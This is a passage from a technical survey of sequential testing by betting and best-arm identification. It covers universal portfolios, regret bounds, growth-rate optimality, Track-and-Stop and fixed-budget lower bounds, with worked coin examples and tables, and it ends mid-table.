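In *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*, Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025) study a simple version of this problem. Each observation gives two e-values, and the gambler puts a share λ of the current wealth on one and the rest on the other. With the coin, a dollar on either side returns two dollars if that side comes up. Putting 60% of the wealth on heads and 40% on tails multiplies the wealth by 1.2 on heads and 0.8 on tails, which is the same as betting a fifth of it on heads and keeping the rest. For an observation X between 0 and 1 and a null mean of μ₀, the two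 e-values are X/μ₀ and (1 − X)/(1 − μ₀).

The information theorist Thomas Cover published a suitable rule in 1991, for dividing money between stocks without forecasting their prices. In his *universal portfolio*, we divide the first dollar among many imaginary gamblers, each of whom keeps the same share λ for ever. If W_n(λ) is the growth of each dollar after n observations, the combined bet on the n-th observation is the average of their shares, weighted by their current wealth:

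λ_n = ∫ λ W_{n−1}(λ) dF(λ) / ∫ W_{n−1}(λ) dF(λ).

F describes the initial division of the dollar. Gamblers whose shares have suited the data so far are richer, so they have more influence on the next bet.

A standard choice of F has a density proportional to 1/√(λ(1 − λ)), which gives extra money to the gamblers with shares near 0 and 1. For the coin, the rule then has a simple form. After m heads in n tosses, it puts a share of

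(m + ½) / (n + 1)

on heads. This is a relative of Laplace's rule, with half an imaginary head and half an imaginary tail. Before the first toss it divides the money equally, which is the same as not betting. After one head it puts three quarters on heads, and after six heads in ten tosses about 59%.

We can measure how much the learning costs by comparing the rule with the best fixed share in hindsight. The *regret* after n observations is

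R_n = max over λ of ln W_n(λ) − ln W_n,

where W_n is the gambler's actual wealth. Cover and Erik Ordentlich proved that, for n ≥ 2, the universal portfolio with this F always satisfies

R_n ≤ ½ ln(n + 1) + ln 2.

The bound requires no assumptions about probabilities, so it holds for every possible sequence of observations. The gambler has at least 1/(2√(n + 1)) of the money they would have had by always betting the best fixed share.

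Suppose 60 of the first 100 tosses land heads. The best share in hindsight is 0.6, which turns one dollar into about 7.49 dollars. The universal portfolio ends with about 60 cents, a regret of 2.5 nats, which is below the bound of 3.0. The gambler has lost money even though the sequence favours heads, because the early bets were too large or on the wrong side.

Averaging over all the shares can be hard to compute. Francesco Orabona and Kwang-Sung Jun suggested a simpler process, which divides the best wealth in hindsight by the largest factor that the regret bound allows. The hindsight wealth is not a valid measure of evidence, because it comes from a bet chosen after the results are known. After the division, the process never exceeds the universal portfolio's wealth, so it is an e-process. In the example, it gives about 37 cents.

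### Why small regret gives the best growth rate

The regret bound grows much more slowly than n. Per toss, it is about 0.03 nats after 100 tosses, 0.0005 after 10,000 and 0.000008 after a million. Regret is *sublinear* if its average per observation tends to zero, as it does here, and sublinear regret is enough to give the best growth rate.

- Let λ* be the share with the largest expected log growth under the true distribution Q, and let ℓ* be that growth per observation. For the 0.6 coin, λ* is 0.6 and ℓ* is 0.0201.
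- Someone who knew Q and always used λ* would have a growth rate of ℓ*, by the law of large numbers.
- The best share in hindsight does at least as well as λ* on every sequence. So the learner's log wealth is at least that of λ*, minus the regret.
- After division by n, the regret disappears in the limit. The learner's growth rate is therefore at least ℓ*.
- No other way of dividing the money has a higher growth rate. The wealth of λ* is the numeraire among these strategies, so the ratio of any rival's wealth to it averages at most 1 under Q. The probability that the rival is ahead by a factor of e^(εn) is then at most e^(−εn). These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one it happens only finitely often, for any ε > 0.

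Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove this for every Q in the alternative at once. The gambler does not need to know Q, or even whether heads or tails is more likely. This makes the method instance-by-instance optimal for the growth rate.

They also prove a result about τ, the number of observations before the wealth reaches 1/α. If ℓ* is positive, then for any method with sublinear regret,

E_Q[τ] / ln(1/α) → 1/ℓ* as α → 0.

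The result requires that the log growth under λ* has a finite moment of some order above 2, so that extreme gains and losses are not too common. Every rival strategy, at every α, satisfies

E_Q[τ] ≥ ln(1/α) / ℓ*.

The upper and lower bounds therefore match to first order. Earlier papers had shown that particular betting strategies eventually reject, and some gave upper bounds on their average rejection times. Waudby-Smith and colleagues report that none had matched a lower bound exactly for these problems.

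The lower bound applies only to methods that divide their money between the two chosen e-values, and to any process whose wealth never exceeds that of such a method. For the coin, this restriction excludes nothing useful, because every fair bet on a toss divides the money between heads and tails. It is also mild when testing whether a bounded mean equals μ₀, since every fair game against that null has this form. In other problems, it can exclude the best tests. Suppose we test whether two samples come from the same distribution by betting on the difference between their means. If the distributions have equal means but different spreads, our wealth won't grow, although it would if we bet on the spread.

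### Why Online Newton Step can fall short

Many papers use a different learning rule called *Online Newton Step*. To test a mean of μ₀, it multiplies the wealth by 1 + γ(X − μ₀) after each observation X, where γ is the bet. It then moves γ in the direction that would have increased the last gain, taking smaller steps as observations accumulate, and keeps γ between −½ and ½.

With heads scored as 1, tails as 0 and μ₀ = 0.5, this limit means the gambler never stakes more than a quarter of their wealth. The test is still consistent, because for any biased coin a small enough stake on the more likely side has a positive growth rate, and Online Newton Step learns to do about as well as the best stake within the limit.

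The limit does not reduce the long-run growth rate for the 0.6 coin, because the best stake is a fifth. For the 0.9 coin, however, the best stake is four fifths. A gambler who can stake at most a quarter has a growth rate of at most 0.9 × ln 1.25 + 0.1 × ln 0.75, or about 0.172, which is less than half of the 0.368 that the best stake gives. At the 5% level, the minimum average time to reject rises from 8.1 tosses to 17.4. The test stays slower by a factor of about two however small α becomes, so it is not optimal even to first order.

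The loss can be greater with other data. In the earlier example, observations are 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability, and the mean under the null is 0.5. The best bet uses γ = −2, which multiplies the wealth by 1.4 when the observation is 0.3 and leaves it unchanged when the observation is 0.5. With γ = −½, an observation of 0.3 multiplies the wealth by only 1.1. The minimum at the 5% level is then about 63 observations, compared with 18 for the best bet.

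Waudby-Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. In one, the true probability of heads was 0.4 and the null hypothesis was that it was at most 0.3, so the best bet lay within the range that Online Newton Step can use, and the method's growth rate approached the optimum. In another, the true probability was 0.9 and the null hypothesis was that it was at most 0.4. Online Newton Step's growth rate stayed well below the optimum, while the methods with sublinear regret reached it.

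The limit on γ ensures that no single observation can destroy most of the wealth, which makes the method easier to analyse. The universal portfolio has no such protection. After 20 heads in a row, it would hold about 130,000 dollars for each dollar it started with, and a tail would then leave it with a twenty-first of that. Its bets can also be hard to compute accurately. In the simulation with the 0.9 coin, Waudby-Smith and colleagues ran into numerical instability at very large sample sizes and plotted the simpler process based on the regret bound instead.

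### The best rate over all e-processes

A result about a restricted class doesn't show whether an e-process outside it could grow faster. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *The optimal betting wealth growth rate*, answer this question for any null and any single alternative Q, if the observations are independent draws from one distribution.

Let a_n be the expected logarithm of the numeraire for a batch of n observations. The value of any e-process at time n is an e-value for that batch, so its expected logarithm is at most a_n, or a_n/n per observation. The product of the numeraires for two separate batches is a valid bet on both, so a_{n+m} is at least a_n + a_m, and a_n/n therefore has a limit. Ram and Ramdas prove that this limit is the best growth rate. We can get as close to it as we like by choosing a long enough block length, betting on each block with its numeraire or a nearly optimal e-value,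 and multiplying the results.

Betting on blocks can be necessary. In the example of the two trick coins, suppose the coin is really fair. No bet on a single toss can grow, because the fair coin belongs to the effective null for one toss. But two tosses with different results rule out both trick coins, so a bet on pairs of tosses succeeds at the first mixed pair.

The gambler who bets on blocks must not report the previous block's wealth in the middle of the next block. Suppose the wealth is one dollar after toss 2, and after toss 4 it will be two dollars if toss 3 was heads and nothing if it was tails. If the old dollar still counted after toss 3, the gambler could stop on tails and keep it, or continue on heads and collect two. With a fair coin, this strategy yields $1.50 on average, which breaks the guarantee. Ram and Ramdas therefore count the wealth as zero in the middle of a block,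 so the test can reject only when a block ends.

Ram and Ramdas show that the best growth rate can be smaller than KL-inf, the quantity in the lower bound on rejection times, although many papers assume the two are equal. In their example, the true distribution Q is uniform between 0 and 1. The null contains a sequence of distributions that are also nearly uniform, but the k-th has a density of only exp(−2^k) for values below 2^(−k).

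An observation below 2^(−k) provides 2^k nats of evidence against the k-th distribution. It has probability 2^(−k) under Q, so it contributes one nat to the average. The other observations lower the average slightly, so the KL divergence from Q to each member of the null lies between 0.69 and 1. The lower bound for a 5% test is then about 4.4 observations.

No test with power one exists in this example. Within n observations, the chance that a test rejects can differ between Q and the k-th distribution by at most n/2^k. For any fixed n, this difference shrinks to zero as k grows, so an error-safe test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting when Q is true. The lower bound of 4.4 is correct, but no test comes close to it.

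This cannot happen if the null is *weakly compact*, meaning that every sequence of distributions in the null has a subsequence that converges to a member of the null. In the example, the sequence converges to Q, which is outside the null. The set of distributions on [0, 1] with a mean of at most 0.5 is weakly compact, and so is the set of coins whose probability of heads is between 0.45 and 0.55. For these nulls, the best growth rate is KL-inf. Ram and Ramdas also prove that a test with power one against a single Q exists at every level α exactly when the best growth rate is positive.

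When the alternative has many members, researchers have found the best growth rate that a single e-process can guarantee against the worst of them. This guarantee is weaker than the result for the universal portfolio, which has the best rate in its class for each alternative separately.

### What first-order optimality hides

The universal portfolio has the same growth rate as a gambler who knows the coin, but it takes longer to reject. We can estimate the delay from the regret bound. If the evidence accumulates at its average rate of 0.0201 nats per toss, the test rejects at roughly the n for which

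0.0201 × n = ln(1/α) + ½ ln(n + 1) + ln 2.

These are the approximate numbers of tosses of the 0.6 coin:

| Level α | Minimum with a known bias | Estimate for the universal portfolio | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 149 | 330 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 343 | 530 | 1.6 |
| One in a million | 686 | 890 | 1.3 |
| 10^(−12) | 1,372 | 1,590 | 1.2 |

These estimates of the delay are approximate because they ignore random variation and use the full regret bound, although the actual regret is usually somewhat smaller. The delay grows only from about 180 tosses to about 220 as α falls from 5% to 10^(−12), so the ratio tends to 1. But at the levels researchers normally use, not knowing the bias roughly doubles the number of tosses.

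A reasonable guess about the alternative can reduce the number of extra tosses needed. Suppose we give half of the first dollar to a gambler who bets as if heads had probability 0.6 and half to the universal portfolio. The combination needs at most ln 2 more nats than the better of the two, as when two tests share the level α. With the 0.6 coin, the combination rejects after about 183 tosses, and it still has the best growth rate if the guess is wrong.

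The theorem also applies to a fixed coin as α tends to zero. If we instead fix α and let the coin approach a fair one, the universal portfolio is not optimal. It spreads its money fairly evenly over the shares near one half. Like the evenly spread mixture for normal data, it therefore needs extra evidence that grows like the logarithm of one over the bias, when an iterated logarithm would be enough. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a bound on rejection times that holds uniformly over many alternatives, but the alternatives' growth rates must stay above some positive number, which excludes coins arbitrarily close to fair.

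### Optimal at one sample size or at all of them

Error-safe tests also seem to have less power than ordinary ones at a planned sample size. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example with 100 normal observations of variance 1, a null mean of 0 and a true mean of 0.3. An ordinary one-sided test has a 91% chance of rejecting the null. Wald's test, which uses the true mean, has a 79% chance of rejecting it by the hundredth observation. If the tester has to estimate the mean as the observations come in, the chance falls to 47%.

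Koning and van Meer show that this loss is avoidable when the sample size is planned. Take any valid test of N observations. At each earlier moment n, calculate

φ_n = the probability, if the null is true, that the final test will reject, given the data so far.

At the start φ_n is at most α, and after N observations it is 1 if the test rejects and 0 if it doesn't. Under the null, its expected value at any stopping time equals its starting value. So the researcher can look at φ_n at any time and still reach the same final decision as the ordinary test, with the same 91% power. When the null contains several distributions, Koning and van Meer calculate φ_n for each one and take the smallest value.

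For the coin, think of the ordinary test as a one-dollar ticket that pays about 19 dollars if 280 tosses give at least 154 heads. Suppose the first 200 tosses give 115 heads. A fair coin would have about a 63% chance of giving at least 39 more heads in the last 80 tosses, so the ticket is now worth about 12 dollars. The researcher could stop there and test new data at a significance level of 63%, and the overall chance of a false rejection would stay at the original level.

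This construction is optimal for the one sample size it was made for, and a losing bet is worth nothing at any later sample size. A researcher who doesn't know when the data will end may want evidence that is nearly as strong as possible at every sample size.

With one distribution in the null and one in the alternative, the likelihood ratio is the numeraire at every sample size, and its successive values form an e-process. When the null contains many distributions, each sample size has its own numeraire, but the sequence of numeraires may not be an e-process. Grünwald and colleagues asked when there is an e-process whose expected logarithm stays within a constant of the best possible value at every sample size.

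Corenflos (2026), in *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes*, gives an example where this is impossible. The observations are normal with an unknown mean. The variance is 1 under the null and s², which is less than 1, under the alternative. To avoid the unknown mean, the numeraire uses only the differences between each observation and the average of the earlier ones. It gains

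κ = (s² − 1 − ln s²) / 2

nats per observation on average, after the first. If s = 0.5, κ is about 0.318.

These numeraires don't form an e-process, because a stopping rule can depend on how far the observations are from the true mean. Let the null be true with mean θ and take s = 0.5. If the first observation equals θ, the second is likely to be close to it, which looks like evidence of a small variance. The numeraire after two observations then averages about 1.26. So if a tester stops after one observation when it is far from θ, and after two when it is close, the expected value of the numeraire at stopping is above 1 under the null. The tester doesn't know θ, but the e-process guarantee has to hold for every stopping rule, including one that uses the correct value by chance.

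Longer samples offer more such opportunities. Corenflos writes the numeraire as a likelihood ratio with a known mean θ, which is a fair bet, multiplied by

s × exp((1 − s²) Z² / 2),

where Z is the number of standard errors between the sample mean and θ, calculated with standard deviation s. A stopping rule can wait for Z to be unusually large. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest values of Z² are about 2 ln ln n, so the logarithm of this factor reaches about (1 − s²) ln ln n. To remain valid at every stopping time, an e-process has to give up about this much evidence.

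Corenflos proves that no e-process can do appreciably better. Consider all sample sizes up to T and all possible means under the alternative. The smallest possible value of the worst loss, measured against someone who knows the mean under the alternative, is

κ + (1 − s² + o(1)) ln ln T,

where o(1) stands for a term that tends to zero as T grows. The constant κ is the cost of not knowing that mean, and it is there even at one planned sample size. One e-process attains the ln ln T rate without choosing T in advance. If the variance under the alternative is at least 1, the loss stays bounded. The paper is a preprint, but Corenflos formalised its results in Lean, a program that checks proofs, with the help of the AI model Claude.

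Koning and van Meer's result is consistent with this, because it concerns one planned sample size. At any single size, an e-process can also match the numeraire by staying at 0 until then. The extra loss appears when one e-process has to be nearly optimal at every size. This loss is in the strength of the evidence when someone stops. A simple decision to reject doesn't incur it here, because the test that rejects when the numeraires reach 1/α is still error-safe. Whether they ever reach that threshold depends only on the differences between observations, and the numeraires are a fair game for a gambler who sees only those differences.

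The loss is also tiny compared with the total evidence. The factor ln ln T is below 4 for every T up to 10^23. With s = 0.5 and T = 100,000, the formula (1 − s²) ln ln T gives about 1.8 nats, while the expected evidence is about 31,800 nats. Corenflos calculated that the extra loss at this T is less than three fifths of the formula's value, or about 1.1 nats, which is as much evidence as three or four observations provide on average. When s is close to 1, each observation provides much less evidence, so the loss given by the formula corresponds to more observations. With s = 0.95, that loss equals the evidence from about 94 of the 100,000 observations.

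## When the learner chooses what to observe

The tests so far take all their observations from one source. An experimenter can often choose between sources, for example by deciding which of several doses to give the next patient. Some choices produce evidence much faster than others, and the best choice usually depends on what the experiment is meant to discover.

Suppose that one of two coins is fair, the other lands heads 90% of the time, and we want to know which is which. Each toss of the biased coin gives an average of 0.368 nats of evidence for the truth, while each toss of the fair coin gives 0.511. The fair coin is more informative because it often lands tails, and tails is five times as probable with the fair coin as with the biased one. At the 5% level, we need on average at least 8.1 tosses of the biased coin or 5.9 of the fair one. We would therefore learn faster by tossing the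 fair coin, but we don't know at the start which coin is fair.

Herman Chernoff published a general solution to such problems in 1959. The paper, reprinted as *Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1992), opens with a scientist whose first experiments are tentative and who becomes more definite as the data come in. His procedure finds the hypothesis that best fits the data so far, then performs the experiment that would be most informative if that hypothesis were true. When there are several rival hypotheses, a single experiment may not distinguish the favoured hypothesis from all of them, so the procedure mixes experiments to make the smallest KL divergence from the favoured hypothesis to any rival as large as possible.

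Chernoff proved that this procedure is asymptotically optimal when there are finitely many possible states of the world. Albert (1961) extended the results to infinitely many states in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*.

### Best-arm identification

The most studied problem of this kind is *best-arm identification*. A learner has K sources of random rewards, called *arms* after the lever of a slot machine, and wants to find the one with the highest mean. The arms could be versions of a web page or treatments in a trial. The learner decides which arm to sample next, when to stop, and which arm to name as the best. We assume here that the learner may sample any arm, however bad, and that its only other goal is to use as few samples as possible.

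A safe learner names a wrong arm with probability at most δ, whatever the true means are, so δ plays the role that α plays for a test. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, also require the learner to stop with probability one. They assume that one arm is strictly the best and that each arm's mean determines its distribution, as with coins or normal data of known variance. Their problem differs from Chernoff's in its measure of performance and in having infinitely many sets of means under each hypothesis (such as "arm 1 is best").

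### The lower bound as a game

Let μ be the list of true means, and let λ be any other list in which a different arm is best. A safe learner must usually name one arm if μ is true and another if λ is true, so the data must distinguish the two. Samples of arm a do this at a rate of KL(μ_a, λ_a) nats each. If τ is the number of samples and w_a is the expected share of them that goes to arm a, the change of measure used for tests with one source gives

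E[τ] × Σ w_a KL(μ_a, λ_a) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ).

The right side is 2.65 nats at δ = 5% and close to ln(1/δ) when δ is small.

This inequality holds for every such λ, and we can treat the choice of λ as a move in a game. The learner picks the shares w. An opponent sees them and picks the wrong world λ that those shares distinguish least well from the truth. The learner wants the information per sample to be large and the opponent wants it to be small. The value of the game is

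1/T* = max over w of min over λ of Σ w_a KL(μ_a, λ_a),

and the average number of samples is at least T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ). The real learner doesn't know μ and can't solve the game at the start. The bound therefore compares the learner with an *oracle* who knows the means, samples in the ideal proportions, and still has to collect enough evidence to rule out every other answer.

For normal rewards with variance 1, the opponent's best move is simple. To make arm a catch up with the best arm, the opponent moves both means to their average, weighted by the shares. (An arbitrarily small extra push then puts arm a ahead.) If Δ_a is the true gap between the two means, the information per sample is

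w_1 w_a / (w_1 + w_a) × Δ_a² / 2,

where arm 1 is the best arm. The opponent then chooses the arm for which this number is smallest.

### Three arms with means 1, 0.8 and 0

Arm 2 is close to arm 1 and hard to rule out, while arm 3 is far behind. The table gives the information per sample for several ways of dividing the samples among the arms. The last column is the reciprocal of the smaller of the two information values.

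| Shares of arms 1, 2 and 3 | Nats per sample against arm 2 | Nats per sample against arm 3 | Samples needed, divided by ln(1/δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0.0033 | 0.083 | 300 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.0045 | 0.041 | 222 |
| 49.5%, 49.5%, 1% | 0.00495 | 0.00495 | 202 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.0050 | 0 | No finite number |

If the three arms get equal shares of the samples, the opponent moves the means of arms 1 and 2 to 0.9. A third of the samples go to arm 3, even though it is much easier to rule out than arm 2. Equal sampling with a suitable stopping rule is safe and consistent, but it needs about 300 ln(1/δ) samples when δ is small.

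The best shares make the two wrong answers equally hard to rule out. Arm 3 then gets 1% of the samples, and T* is about 202. The learner still has to sample arm 3, because otherwise the opponent could raise that arm's mean above 1 without changing anything the learner sees. At δ = 5%, the lower bound is about 535 samples, of which about five go to arm 3.

The second row also shows that the shares don't have to be exact. Giving arm 3 ten times its ideal share raises the total by only 10%.

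### Track-and-Stop

Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, *Track-and-Stop*, learns the right shares while it samples. In the version that they found slightly more efficient in practice, each round goes as follows:

1. Estimate every arm's mean by the average of its samples so far.
2. Solve the game as if these estimates were the true means, which gives a set of target shares.
3. If any arm has fewer than about √t − K/2 samples after t rounds, sample the one with the fewest.
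4. Otherwise, sample the arm that is furthest below its target share.
5. Stop if the evidence against every other answer exceeds a threshold, and name the arm with the highest average.

Step 3, the *forced exploration*, protects the learner from misleading early samples. Suppose the first sample of arm 1 is −2, while the estimates for the other two arms are correct. Arm 1 then looks very poor, and the game assigns it only about 2% of the samples, so the mistake is slow to correct. Forced exploration ensures that arm 1 has about 30 samples after 1,000 rounds, whatever the estimates. Garivier and Kaufmann found that forced exploration rarely matters in practice. But if the second and third arms are equally good, an algorithm without it may have a positive probability of never stopping.

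The stopping rule goes back to Chernoff. For normal rewards with variance 1, the evidence that arm a is better than arm b is

Z = N_a N_b / (N_a + N_b) × (difference between their averages)² / 2,

where N_a and N_b are the numbers of samples. This is the log of a likelihood ratio. It compares the best explanation of the data in which a is at least as good as b with the best explanation in which it isn't better. The learner stops when one arm has enough evidence against each of the others.

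The threshold has to be somewhat higher than ln(1/δ), because the learner checks the evidence after every round and doesn't know the means. For coins, Garivier and Kaufmann prove that ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) is high enough. The proof works for any way of choosing the arms, so a learner that samples in poor proportions still errs with probability at most δ, though it takes longer.

Track-and-Stop matches the lower bound for the following reasons:

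- Forced exploration gives every arm more and more samples, so the estimates converge to the true means.
- The best shares change continuously with the means, so the target shares converge to the best ones, and the actual shares follow. Forced exploration needs only about √t samples per arm, which is a vanishing proportion of t.
- The evidence against the hardest wrong answer then grows at a rate of 1/T* nats per sample.
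- The learner stops when this evidence reaches ln(1/δ) plus a term of order ln t. As δ tends to zero, ln(1/δ) becomes much larger than the extra term, and the average number of samples divided by ln(1/δ) tends to T*.

For coins, this matches the lower bound to first order. For the other distributions, the proof uses a threshold that brings the limit arbitrarily close to T*.

A single algorithm does this for every list of means with a unique best arm. Track-and-Stop is therefore instance-by-instance optimal.

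### How small δ has to be

The extra term in the threshold is large at ordinary error levels. Garivier and Kaufmann give an example with three coins that land heads with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The best shares of tosses are about 39%, 42% and 19%, so the second-best coin gets slightly more tosses than the best. T* is about 12, which makes the lower bound at δ = 5% about 32 tosses. If evidence accumulates at its average rate, reaching the proven threshold takes about 110 tosses, more than three times the lower bound. At δ = 10^(−12), the lower bound is about 330 tosses and reaching the threshold takes about 420.

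Much of this excess comes from the proof. Garivier and Kaufmann's simulations suggest that the much lower threshold ln((ln t + 1)/δ) is still cautious in practice, although they couldn't prove that it is safe. Track-and-Stop did well in their tests at δ = 10%, but only slightly better than a simpler method that samples all the remaining arms in turn and eliminates an arm once the evidence against it is strong enough.

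Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht (2017), in *The Simulator*, object to the lower bound itself. The oracle already knows the best shares, so the bound leaves out the observations needed to find them. These can outnumber all the others when the learner knows something about how the means are related.

In their example, the rewards are normal with variance 1, and the learner knows that the means are non-negative and add up to 1. One arm has a mean of 0.9. If any other arm were best, this arm's mean would be at most 0.5, so each of its samples provides at least 0.08 nats of evidence against every other answer. An oracle that samples only this arm therefore needs at most about 33 samples at δ = 5%, however many arms there are. A real learner has to find the arm first, and with 1,000 arms, 33 samples leave at least 967 untried.

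Simchowitz and colleagues prove a second lower bound that includes this cost. They shuffle the arms at random, so that a learner can't succeed by happening to start with the right one. Even if the learner knows the list of means and only the order is unknown, the average number of samples is at least a constant times

Σ 1/Δ_a²,

summed over all arms except the best. In the example, this sum grows in proportion to the number of arms. It doesn't depend on δ, so it disappears from the limit as δ tends to zero. But when the gaps are all similar, the limit describes the problem accurately only once δ is exponentially small in the number of arms.

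The oracle lower bound gives the number of samples needed to verify an answer, and the new lower bound gives the number needed to find out where to sample. A correct account of how many samples a learner needs includes both. Neither bound contradicts the optimality of Track-and-Stop, which is a claim about the limit as the allowed error probability goes to zero.

The objection is weaker when the means are unrelated. The learner then has to rule out every other arm separately, so T* already includes a sum of the same form. The oracle bound can still be too low by a logarithmic factor. If n − 1 arms are equally good and one is better by Δ, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the learner must sample some arms, including the best, about ln(n)/Δ² times. With many arms, a few mediocre ones will look excellent by luck, and the learner needs extra samples to tell them from the best. They used these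 results to design an algorithm that outperformed existing ones in their experiments.

### Later algorithms

Track-and-Stop also has to solve the game again in every round, which can take a lot of computation. *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification* (2024) lists this and forced exploration as the main drawbacks of Track-and-Stop and describes two kinds of later work. One algorithm replaces the exact solution with two simple learning rules, one for the learner and one for the opponent, that play the game against each other, and it samples arms in the proportions the learner's rule gives. A 2022 algorithm has an optimal guarantee at a given δ, not only in the limit.

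If two arms are tied for best, the oracle bound is infinite, because the opponent can put either one ahead with an arbitrarily small change. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (Truong, 2025) considers a learner who knows how many arms are tied and only needs to name one of them. The paper derives a new lower bound for this case and proves that Track-and-Stop, with a stopping rule that allows for ties, matches it.

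*Exploration in the Limit* (Cho and Kallus, 2026) weakens the safety guarantee instead. Cho and Kallus argue that an exact limit on errors forces practitioners to use loose inequalities or assume a particular family of distributions. Their method takes a minimum number of samples before it can stop, and its error probability is guaranteed to be at most δ only in the limit as this minimum grows. In exchange, it handles rewards whose distribution has an unknown shape. Its worst-case number of samples matches the best possible number for normal rewards with known variances under an exact guarantee. But it isn't a faster safe method in the original sense, because its guarantee is weaker at any actual sample size.

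### Betting on whichever arm gives the most evidence

Sometimes it is enough to know that at least one arm works. For example, a company may want to show that a drug has an effect at some dose before asking which dose is best. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026) study this problem in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*. They test the *global null*, under which every arm is ineffective, against the alternative that at least one arm works.

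Rejecting a hypothesis can be far easier than finding the best arm. Suppose two coins land heads with probabilities 0.9 and 0.89. A learner needs about 20,000 tosses on average to name the better coin at δ = 5%. Someone who knows the probabilities needs about eight to reject, at the same level, the hypothesis that both coins are fair.

Choosing the arms adaptively doesn't make the test less safe. If every coin is fair, a bet on the next toss is fair whichever coin the gambler picks, as long as the gambler picks it and places the bet before seeing the result. Rejecting when the wealth reaches 1/α is therefore still error-safe. The hard part is choosing the coin that makes the wealth grow fastest.

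Sandoval and colleagues call an e-process *multi-armed log-optimal* if, under every distribution in the alternative and with probability one,

lim inf (n → ∞) [ (ln W_n)/n − (ln W′_n)/n ] ≥ 0

for every rival W′ in a stated class. The rivals divide their money among a fixed number of e-values in each round, as in the single-arm version of the problem. They can know which arm and which bet are best, and they can also see the past results of arms that they didn't sample. The gambler sees only the results of the chosen arms.

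The paper's algorithm, SPRUCE, achieves this. It scores each arm by taking the growth rate of the best fixed bet in hindsight on that arm and adding a margin for uncertainty. The margin shrinks as the arm gets more samples and grows slowly with the total number of rounds. SPRUCE always samples the arm with the highest score, so it picks arms that have a high growth rate or few samples. It runs a separate universal portfolio on each arm and multiplies the results.

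The proof splits the shortfall into the universal portfolio's regret on each arm, which is logarithmic, and the growth lost by sampling inferior arms. Sandoval and colleagues show that this second part is also logarithmic, so both vanish after division by n. Standard results about bandits don't cover the second part, because the gambler never observes how much the best bet would have earned and because the logarithm of a bet's return can be an arbitrarily large negative number. The proof shows that the best bet incurs such losses rarely enough, although other bets may not.

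SPRUCE's growth rate is therefore the highest that any combination of arm and fixed bet can achieve. The method's average rejection time, divided by ln(1/α), tends to the reciprocal of this rate as α tends to zero, and no other method in the class has a smaller ratio at any α.

Suppose a learner tests whether three coins are all fair, when their probabilities of heads are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If the learner tosses them in turn and places the best bet on each, its log wealth grows by an average of 0.129 nats per toss. Always tossing the third coin raises this to 0.368, the rate SPRUCE reaches in the limit. In simulations by Sandoval and colleagues, SPRUCE's growth rate eventually matched that of a gambler who knew the best arm from the start, while sampling in turn or at random had much lower rates.

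At ordinary significance levels, the advantage may be small. With the smallest exploration setting that the proof allows and the other setting equal to 1, a coin's margin is still about half a nat after 1,000 tosses of that coin alone, which is more than the best coin's growth rate. At the 5% level, the test would usually reject long before SPRUCE had learned to concentrate on the third coin.

### When the number of samples is fixed

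In the *fixed-budget* version of best-arm identification, the learner has exactly T samples and tries to minimize the probability of a wrong answer, with no set error level δ to meet. For example, a company might have a month to test several designs. For reasonable methods, the error probability falls roughly like e^(−rT), so a larger rate r is better.

The natural benchmark is again an oracle who knows the means and divides the samples in the best fixed proportions. A version of Track-and-Stop is a natural candidate for matching this oracle on every instance. In *Open Problem* (2022), Chao Qin asked whether any algorithm attains the best rate on every instance. A problem has a *complexity* if some algorithm does. Degenne (2023) proved in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* that several simple problems have no complexity.

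His clearest example is a quality check in which the learner has to decide whether all K components of a system have means above a threshold or at least one is below it.

- Run any consistent algorithm when every component is just above the threshold. The shares of the samples add up to 1, so some component gets at most 1/K of them on average.
- Now suppose this component is faulty, with a mean well below the threshold. By a change of measure, the chance that its samples look like those of a sound component is at least about e^(−DT/K), where D is the KL divergence of a sound component from the faulty one.
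- On such data the algorithm usually reports that everything is sound, as it must when that is true.
- An oracle who knew which component to suspect could give it nearly all T samples. Its error probability would be about e^(−DT), because the sound components are so close to the threshold.

So for every algorithm there are instances on which its rate is about K times worse than the oracle's. With ten components, when the oracle's chance of an error is one in ten billion, the algorithm's can be about one in ten. Sampling all the components equally gives a rate at most K times worse than the oracle's, so it is optimal by this worst-case standard, even though it doesn't use its observations to choose which components to sample.

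This difficulty doesn't arise with a fixed error level, because a learner that starts badly can keep sampling until it has enough evidence. Such runs are rare and have little effect on the average number of samples. With a fixed budget, errors come entirely from rare misleading runs, and in those runs the learner may also choose the wrong shares. An algorithm can therefore have a worse error rate than the oracle even if its shares converge to the oracle's.

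Whether best-arm identification has a complexity depends on the number of arms and their distributions. With two normal arms of known variance, the best way to divide observations between the arms doesn't depend on their means, so one fixed design is optimal for all means and the problem has a complexity. Degenne shows that there is no complexity with two coins, although his proof uses coins that land heads at most about once in a billion tosses. For normal arms with variance 1, his result requires about 380 billion arms, and he conjectures that it holds for small numbers of arms above two.

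*Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) proves this for three or more arms, and for every family of distributions in a broad class that includes normal distributions and coin flips. The proof starts from an instance in which arm 1 is slightly better than arm 2 and the others are far worse. In one variant, arm 2 is much better than arm 1, and in each of the others, a different trailing arm becomes the best. Detecting the first change takes samples of arms 1 and 2, while detecting each of the others takes samples of the trailing arm that changed. No division of the samples is good enough for all the variants.

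For normal arms with variance 1, the oracle's rate is better on some instance by a factor of at least

1 + Σ 1/(1 + √(j − 1))², summed over j from 3 to K.

The last column shows what this means when the oracle's error probability is one in a million, if we consider only the exponential rates:

| Number of arms | Factor, at least | Error probability of any single algorithm on its worst instance, at least about |
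|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.17 | 1 in 130,000 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1 in 2,100 |
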